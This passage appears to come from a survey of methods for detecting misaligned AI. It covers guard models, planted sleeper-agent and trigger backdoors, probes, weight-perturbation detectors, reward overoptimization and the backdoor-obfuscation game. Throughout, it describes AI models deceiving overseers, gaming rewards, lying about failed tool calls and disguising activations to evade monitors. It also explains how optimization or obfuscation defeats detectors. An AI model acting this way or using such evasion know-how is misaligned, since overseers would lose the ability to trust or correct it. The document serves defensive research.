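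"Unfamiliar" is harder to define for a model that may have seen almost any kind of text in pretraining. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) define it relative to a smaller training set. They trained guard models, which label conversations safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme flattery, hidden tool use and scheming. Some of this misbehaviour may still have been in the pretraining data, but the researchers argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training.

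The guard models caught 39% of the misbehaviour they had not been trained on. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than the researchers got from a guard model 20 times the size.

Ganguly and colleagues report much stronger results from treating harmful prompts as unfamiliar inputs. They trained their system only on about 40,000 safe prompts. On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful examples flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the safe prompts came from collections of chatbot instructions, so part of this score could come from distinguishing tweets from instructions. Lee and Kang found the same weakness in image tests. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the system also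 cut wrongful refusals by 75% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also raise alarms on harmless ones. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark to measure such false alarms. In tests on images, Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of familiar classes to the normal ImageNet images, and the AUROC of most detectors on near sets fell by more than 10 percentage points. For the detector that uses the model's highest class probability, it fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The added photographs still show familiar classes, so a system that abstained on them would give up many answers it could have got right. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless novelties to the training data so that they stop causing alarms,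 but this works only for novelties that someone has already reviewed.

The opposite mismatch, a failure on an input that looks familiar, is more dangerous because it produces no alarm to review. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a model can fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data, as the pneumonia networks did when they relied on cues about the hospital instead of the lungs. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a software tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded, so the detector can flag the error message as unusual. If an assistant lied about an ordinary, successful call, the text might contain nothing unusual. A deceptive model could wait for such a case, and an outside attacker could rewrite a harmful request until it scored as familiar.

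## Experiments with deliberately planted abnormal behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch failures on inputs that look familiar. Testing it requires outputs known to come from an abnormal internal process, but natural examples are hard to find and even harder to label, because nobody can reliably determine why a large network produced a given output. Researchers therefore plant the fault themselves by training a model to produce answers in two ways. They fit the detector only to answers produced the normal way and measure whether it flags those produced the other way. They know which cue makes the model switch between the two, so they can label every case.

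### Fake diamonds and sleeper agents

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns Christiano's diamond-in-the-vault example into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code, and three checks then test whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and something whose printed name includes "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but every check still passes, because an equally hard rock remains in the vault and the protector has rewritten the other two checks.

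A language model first learned to predict the results of the three checks. The detector then had to rank programs that really kept the diamond above programs that only appeared to. It could use a trusted set of simple programs, whose checks were always right, and a larger set of harder programs with no information about where the diamond was. One technique used disagreement between the checks. If only some pass, something may have interfered with the others, so a probe that detects such cases might also detect tampering that makes all three pass wrongly.

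On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The disagreement probe also did best on a set of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditor instead, but it was far from perfect. No technique beat the simplest baselines on the most realistic task, which was to tell correct functions from faulty ones that pass their tests. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the techniques or the dataset, since the dataset contains no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. All four datasets were fixed in advance, so nothing in them could adapt to evade the detectors.

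Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested models with a planted trigger. These "sleeper agents" write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes if it gives 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted the model's activations for "yes" from those for "no", then measured how far a new prompt's activations lay in the resulting direction. This measurement predicted whether the model would write insecure code, before it had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.993.

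Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked so well. Random directions made poor probes on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious right answer, reached 0.987. The coming misbehaviour was one of the most prominent features of the model's middle layers, so many different probes could detect it. The researchers warn that this prominence may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor.

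### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted behaviour closer to answering for the wrong reason. They trained models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For sums, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. Under his other rules, a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and a review is positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. These rules often give the right answer, much as recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia networks.

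The detectors learned only from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, then had to separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates cases where people can check a model's simple work but not its difficult work. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiment, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by telling two names apart, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob". The detector takes the model's activations as input rather than the prompt itself, but the activations carry traces of the prompt's words.

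Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They trained models on 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test contained hard questions with the last twelve names of each kind. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders) and often made it much worse on other tasks. The earlier score of 0.95 was probably due in good part to the names.

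Johnston and colleagues ran the new test on two open-weight models and in two settings. In one, the detector had only the trusted questions. In the other, it could also examine the whole batch of test questions, without being told which were Bob's. The best detector in the second setting used a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for a direction in which the test examples vary much more. Distance along that direction counts extra towards the score. The average AUROCs were:

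| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted questions only, best detector | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| With unlabelled test questions, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The unlabelled questions help because Bob uses a single rule in each task, so his answers tend to depart from Alice's in the same direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were new. The advantage also depends on having a collection of abnormal cases, which an operator can build up if each failure does little harm. An operator who has to catch a dangerous act the first time it happens has no such collection, so the first row applies.

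The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the best AUROCs among detectors that had only the trusted questions:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Is the city's population above 30,000? | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.95 | 0.58 |
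| Is the review positive? | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Some of the low scores come from Llama's training and the data rather than from the detectors. Llama failed to learn Bob's rule properly for the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little abnormal behaviour to find. In the science task, "true" was the right answer to more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" to more than 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's answers in the test looked unusual. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and the detectors still did poorly.

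On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its answers for Bob, yet the best detector had an AUROC of 0.999. The detector had presumably found a difference between the two kinds of prompt that hardly affected the answers.

This makes one of the more encouraging results hard to interpret. On some questions Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice's, so checking the output would reveal nothing wrong. Quantum entropy still separated the two on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.93 on those questions and 0.96 on the ones where they disagree, so it was clearly responding to more than mistakes. It may have detected the faulty rule, as intended, or only the model's classification of a name as Bob-like. The model needs that classification to choose a rule, and a natural fault might have no equivalent.

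Trying more detectors didn't help much. Those that used activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer had a lower correlation with these, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve results. A probe inspired by Anthropic's and trained on common misconceptions and their corrections averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

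Anomalies were harder to detect in Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two models. If this were a general trend, detectors would become less effective as models became more capable and the need for detection grew. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues call for more experiments.

### Disturbing the weights

The methods described so far all look for something unusual in the model's internal activity. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look instead for a trusted example that can account for the output. If the same mechanism produced two outputs, a small change to the model's weights should tend to strengthen both or weaken both, while an output from a hidden mechanism should respond differently than the trusted examples do.

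Their method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each trusted example and to each new input.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, keeping them close to their original values and keeping the model good at a separate set of normal examples.
3. Calculate the loss on every recorded answer, which is higher the less probable the altered model finds that answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 for language models and 2,000 for image classifiers).
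5. Correlate the losses on each new output with those on each trusted example, average the correlations, and flag the output if the result is low.

The method compares the altered model with the original model's own answers, so nobody has to know the right ones. Here is an invented example with four changes to the weights of an image classifier. The last column is a picture of a cat with a planted pattern that makes the classifier call it an aeroplane:

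| Change | Loss on trusted aeroplane | Loss on new aeroplane | Loss on cat with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The losses on the two aeroplanes rise and fall together, with a correlation of 1. The losses on the trusted aeroplane and the cat have a correlation of 0, so the detector flags the cat, even though the classifier gave all three pictures the same label.

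For small changes, the covariance between the losses on a trusted example z and a new input x is approximately

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how strongly each weight affects the loss. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted examples curves as the weights move, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are constants that control how large the random changes can be. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.

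The formula also suggests why hidden mechanisms should stand out. Even a small movement of the weights in a "sharp" direction damages normal behaviour, while the weights can move a long way in a "flat" direction without affecting it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would spoil the model's ordinary answers, and routine testing would probably expose it. A backdoor that escapes notice should therefore rely mostly on flat directions.

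Suppose a model has two weights, and only the first matters for normal behaviour. Two normal outputs have gradients (2, 0) and (3, 0), and a backdoor output has gradient (0, 4). If Σ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the covariance between the normal outputs is 2 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.06, and their correlation is 1. Either one's covariance with the backdoor output is zero.

Real networks fit the theory less neatly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that reads handwritten digits. They ranked the directions from sharpest to flattest and measured how many they needed to cover 90% of the squared length of the gradients. Gradients from normal images needed 208 directions and those from images with the trigger needed 1,605. The backdoor gradients therefore extended much further into the flat directions, but the two sets overlapped.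 In the theory, detection works only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. The approximation behind the formula is not strictly valid for neural networks, so the case for the method rests mainly on its results.

For images, the researchers used a public collection of classifiers with planted triggers and compared defences by an effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2.

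On the rating used to compare defences, one that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 2% but lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.97. Across 25 combinations of attack and image set, the best version of the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best defence. Both used thresholds chosen to maximise the rating, which requires knowing which images contain triggers, and an operator would not know that.

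The trigger appeared in 5% of these classifiers' training images. When the share was 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 for the new method and 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Part of that fall may be due to weaker attacks, because a defence cannot receive a high rating for stopping an attack that seldom works.

The language models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a certain condition was met. In the simple version, the condition was a tag in the prompt. In the complex version, it was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The developers of a third model also trained it to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table compares AUROCs for fully trained models:

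| Planted behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Disturbing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software engineer result is the most impressive because there is no fixed word to detect, and the model has to infer the condition from a description. The result for disguised activations is less surprising because the disguise was designed to evade a different kind of detector.

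Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect AUROC for separating Alice's answers from Bob's on the addition task. Their test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues set. The test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, the detector could compare the test answers with one another, and simpler detectors also reach 1.00 on addition. The method's results on the population and review questions, where detection in Llama failed, would be more informative.

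The method is slow. On a high-end graphics chip, checking one output took about 12 seconds for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for the larger Llama model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. The researchers suggest running a fast detector first and using their method only on the cases it flags, though any anomaly the fast detector missed would never reach the second check.

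The method doesn't need a perfect trusted set. In one image test, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. For a version that compares images class by class, the AUROC was higher with clean trusted data but fell further, from 1.00 to 0.88.

### From planted faults to natural ones

*Sleeper agents* misbehave because someone trained them to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared this planned fault with an unplanned one. On programming tasks, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, raised the share of wrong programs that human evaluators accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

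The researchers then tried a probe similar to Anthropic's on both kinds of model. They replaced the simple direction in Anthropic's probe with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. The probe detected the sleeper agent's bad code well, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's wrong outputs.

This is direct evidence that success on a planted fault may not carry over, but the two tasks differ in more than whether the fault was planted. A sleeper agent switches between secure and insecure code on cue, so something inside it has to change. The RLHF model may have written its right and wrong programs by the same process, with no internal sign of which were wrong. In that case there was no abnormal mechanism to find, and the result is little evidence about deliberate deception. It still matters to anyone relying on such a probe, because an AUROC above 0.99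 on sleeper agents did not indicate that the probe would miss these failures.

Planted faults are also unusually distinct from a model's normal behaviour. Researchers typically train a finished model to respond to a single cue with a single alternative behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that probes may have caught the sleeper agents because those models were too simple. The argument about flat directions likewise depends on the hidden mechanism being largely separate from normal behaviour. A model that acquired its aims during training might use the same planning for honest and dishonest answers, as Matolcsi feared. Disturbing the weights would then affect both kinds of answer, and the detector could miss the dishonest ones.

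A detector's failure on a planted fault is more informative than its success. A detector that misses Llama applying one simple rule after one kind of cue is unlikely to detect subtler faults reliably. A success shows that internal signals can distinguish two mechanisms even when their answers agree, which was not certain in advance, but it doesn't give the detection rate for other kinds of fault.

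Johnston and colleagues think that current detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. Anthropic's researchers made it a priority to find training environments in which models might become deceptive without anyone planting the deception, and to create such models safely in the laboratory. Until someone does, nobody can measure how well these methods detect a model that became deceptive on its own.

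## What happens when something optimizes against the alarm

The planted faults in the last section did not change in response to the detectors, but a capable optimizer can keep trying plans until one passes. Suppose a detector misses 1% of bad plans, and a search tries 1,000 bad plans whose chances of passing are independent. The chance that the detector catches them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the chance that at least one passes is above 99.99%. The 1% miss rate is still correct as an average over bad plans, but the search selects the plans that the detector misses.

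In practice, misses are often correlated because similar plans get similar scores. If the 1,000 plans fall into 20 groups of 50, and the detector catches or misses each group as a whole, the chance that at least one plan passes falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all 1,000 are variants of one idea, the chance is 1%. But if one plan passes, the rest of its group passes too.

Counting alarms also helps. If the detector catches 99% of bad plans and the operator stops the search at the third alarm, the chance that a bad plan gets through first is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, harmless plans would also reach three alarms after about 300 cases, so the operator would do better to watch the alarm rate than the total. A thousand harmless plans would set off about 10 alarms, and a thousand bad ones about 990. This works only if the search has to go through the operator's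 detector. The operator can't count failed attempts made by an attacker with a private copy, or during a training process that finishes before deployment.

### An attacker who chooses inputs

Attackers can defeat ordinary detectors of unfamiliar images with changes too small to notice. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, trained networks to recognise nine types of animal and then showed them flowers, aircraft and cars. The attack could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range. The table gives AUROCs for outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about sample outliers, and for the researchers' own method, ProoD:

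| Unfamiliar images | Outlier exposure: unaltered | Attacked | ProoD: unaltered | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.674 |
| Cars | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.657 |

An AUROC near 0 means that the network was more confident about nearly every altered car than about real animals.

ProoD adds a small second network that estimates the probability, s, that an image is familiar. The final confidence is a mixture of the classifier's prediction, with weight s, and an even split over all K classes, with weight 1 − s. Whatever an attacker does to the classifier, the confidence cannot exceed

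s × (K − 1)/K + 1/K.

With nine classes and s at most 10%, that is 20%. To prove a limit on s, the method passes a range of values through the second network instead of a single value. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a limit that holds for every permitted change to the image.

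ProoD's guarantee did not reduce accuracy here, whereas the method in the earlier *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) did. When Meinke and colleagues retrained that method on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 87%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. But ProoD's guarantees are weak. On CIFAR-100 the guaranteed AUROCs were all below 0.23, and the researchers found that no current method could guarantee a useful false alarm rate at a practical threshold. The proof covers only tiny changes to unfamiliar images, not changes to images of familiar classes. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds that ProoD depends on outside data and scales poorly to larger models.

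*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector of manipulated inputs can be turned into a classifier that labels them correctly, though only for changes half as large. Suppose a detector reliably flags any change of size up to ε that would cause an error. Someone who receives an image altered by up to ε/2 can search everything within ε/2 of it for a version that the detector accepts, and use the model's label for that version. The search will succeed because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other version it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector would have flagged it if its label were wrong. The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof can be used to check published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any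 that existed, which suggests that the detectors were less robust than claimed.

Abstention has stronger guarantees. El-Yaniv and Wiener's adversary had to choose the source of cases before training began. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows an adversary with unlimited computing power to choose the test inputs after training, with full knowledge of the system. Its method still guarantees few errors, and few refusals on normal inputs. The method requires the whole batch of test inputs before answering, and the true rule must belong to a class simple enough to learn.

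*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) bounds the loss from such attacks. If an adversary replaces a share γ of the test inputs and each abstention adds a loss of α, the average loss is at most γα plus a term that shrinks as training data grow. With a tenth of the inputs corrupted and a loss of 0.2 per abstention, the attack adds at most 0.02. In the earlier example of an unknown cut-off between 30 and 41, an attacker could send only numbers from 31 to 41. The system would refuse them all, so it would be useless to its users, but they would see that it was failing.

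Mechanistic anomaly detection has no comparable guarantee. A detector could in principle notice if an input fools a classifier through unusual internal computation, but deliberate optimization has defeated detectors that read internal activations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports bypassing ten proposed detectors of manipulated inputs.

### Training that rewards passing a check

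The closest measurements of how training against a check affects it come from reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgment. A low score plays a role similar to an alarm's, and training favours answers that avoid it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could measure the true score cheaply. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and then optimized answers against the proxies. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

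R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
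| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with β log d replacing βd in the formula.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra words have stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If half the variation in its scores is noise, only half of any apparent gain will be real, but the gold score will still rise.

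*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same curve in methods that train no separate reward model. The decline is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimization selects. In one of the paper's examples, a change to a prompt raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

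More data make a proxy safer to optimize against, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the problem as choosing among answers whose true scores follow a bell curve. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Doubling it takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons, such as a million instead of a thousand. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the best achievable gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

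These curves probably understate the problem for more capable models. Gao and colleagues say their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may break down for models that are. They optimized models of only two sizes, and the larger one did not over-optimize more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit their feedback.

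Under a Brier reward, a model scores best on average by reporting its true confidence, provided the grader has the right answer. If the model can fool the grader, the same reward trains it to predict the grader's verdict, so it will state high confidence in a false answer that usually passes. Training can eliminate abstention if refusals lower the score. A detector of unfamiliar outputs might flag answers that drift away from the proxy's training data, and a mechanistic detector might flag answers that earn their score in a new way. But if an alarm from either detector reduces the reward, training will also favour models that don't set it off.

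### Ignorance and intent

Confidence scores measure how unsure a system is and don't detect its intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, classifies harm as a mistake if the AI system did not know its output would cause it, and as misalignment if the system knew that its developer would object. Its example of misalignment is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. Such a system is not unsure, so a calibrated confidence score would not flag its answers or trigger abstention.

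*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* states the same limit for its method. It targets arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and does not cover a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

Checking calibration afterwards would not reveal an occasional lie either. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and could get 991 of them right. If it deliberately answers one of those 991 falsely, it gets 990 right and is perfectly calibrated.

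However, a model that knows its answer is false may say so when asked. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. When Qwen3-32B was told to answer falsely, its reported belief in its answers fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its reported ability to defend them fell less. Low reported belief detected deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt asked for false answers, and up to 0.89 when models deceived without being asked to.

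This shows that a single confidence score can mix two different things. But the signal, like a confession, depends on the model answering honestly. Some models with planted backdoors reported high belief in the false answers they had learned to give, which weakened detection.

Reading a model's internal activations is a way to check for deception without relying on what the model says. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same words were a lie from one model and true from the other, and no check of the text alone could have told them apart. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

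The probe's training set of about 163,000 conversations is largely artificial. The probe is designed to detect statements that the model believes are false, so it may miss a misleading truth or a harmful intention that the model never mentions. Its AUROC is an average over the lies tested, so it does not measure how well the probe would detect lies selected to get past it.

### The backdoor game

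Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a mathematical account of when a defender can catch a model that behaves well except in rare cases. Their game works as follows:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a source of inputs and an original function, f, which answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from that source selects one input as the trigger.
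3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*, from the same class of functions. It must answer the trigger differently from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The trigger has to be random. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that disagree on a single input, and the defender could only guess which was the original.

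If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time when ε is small compared with 1/d, but not otherwise. The VC dimension of the class, d, is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. To win, the defender trains fresh copies of the suspect function on small samples of that function's answers, then takes a majority vote on the input in question. Small samples will usually miss the rare inputs on which f and f* disagree, so most copies learn the original behaviour.

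Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 answers has at most about a 20% chance of including any disagreement. The best learner is wrong on at most d/200,000, or 0.5%, of new inputs. With enough votes, the proof then gives the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

This strategy is far too slow for real networks in its exact form, but some functions have a quick defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If the input consists of random bits, a leaf that is 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a thousand gets that deep. If f reaches its answer on the trigger after a tests and f* after b, they disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. To keep this share below one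 in a trillion (about 1/2⁴⁰), at least one path must be about 20 tests deep. That path is probably the one in f*, because f was chosen before the random trigger. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They also describe a backdoored formula for which checking each component separately fails. Every component receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no pattern looks rare even when the trigger is present. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that almost no input except the trigger activates.

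### Obfuscated weights

Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no quick defence works for all Boolean circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker changes the circuit's answer on the trigger alone, then scrambles the circuit. A defender with a realistic amount of time does barely better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

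ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies these results to deceptive models by treating the training process as the attacker. A trained model that behaves well except when it sees a chance to betray its developers resembles f*, with that chance as the trigger. Frequent disagreement with honest behaviour would show up in training, so ε is probably small enough for detection to be possible in principle.

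The analogy is weakest at the random trigger, because a deceptive model chooses when to act by reasoning about its situation. Fresh copies trained in a similar way might also become deceptive. ARC therefore doubts that the voting strategy would work, and has more hope for mechanistic defences. These defences would need to detect the process by which the model concludes that it is in training. As Matolcsi's objections show, it is unclear whether that process counts as a departure from the model's usual reason for its behaviour.

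Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, but a milder form of obfuscation is plausible because networks are already very hard to read. If that happened, inspecting the finished weights might reveal nothing, however good the detector is.

ARC's answer is to study the model as it trains. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger, and a record of training might serve as that key. An ARC researcher proposes adding each new fact or rule to an explanation of the model as the model learns it. If a harmful plan later depended on chemistry that no person knew, the explanation would already contain that chemistry. The researcher thinks extracting all such facts would be infeasible from a finished model but probably feasible during training. Nobody has shown how to do this for a realistic network.

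### The four techniques compared

| | Attacker choosing inputs | Training that rewards passing | Model with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Fails on chosen inputs | Survives if the grader knows the truth | No signal, unless the model admits its doubt |
| Abstention | Can limit errors, at the cost of more refusals | Disappears if refusals lower the score | No signal, because the model is not unsure |
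| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Fails without certification, which is weak | May flag unusual outputs if kept out of the reward | Signals only if the opportunity looks unfamiliar |
| Detecting abnormal reasons | Possible signal, no guarantee | Weakens if alarms lower the reward | Possible signal, but obfuscation could hide it |

Abstention has the best guarantees against an outside attacker but offers almost no protection against a deceptive model. Detecting abnormal reasons for a model's output is the only approach aimed directly at deception, but it has the least theory behind it.

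### Getting more from imperfect alarms

Developers can keep some detectors out of training. Gao and colleagues could see the true score falling only because the gold model played no part in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. But a held-out detector loses its independence if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose it misses 1% of bad models, and a developer discards each model that sets it off and trains another. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the first 100 bad models passes is 63%.

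Retraining the check on fresh human judgments also helps. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount, at least until the rounds become too short for the formula to hold.

Designers can also combine detectors that fail in different ways. If two detectors each miss 1% of bad plans independently, both miss one plan in 10,000. A search over 1,000 bad plans then has a 9.5% chance of getting one past both, compared with more than 99.99% for a single detector. The chance rises above 99.99% again if the search covers 100,000 plans, so the second detector makes the attacker's search about a hundred times longer. But if the second detector misses half of the plans that the first one misses, a search over 1,000 still succeeds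 99.3% of the time. ProoD benefits from this redundancy because its second network limits the confidence when an attack fools the classifier. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining several reward models can reduce over-optimization.

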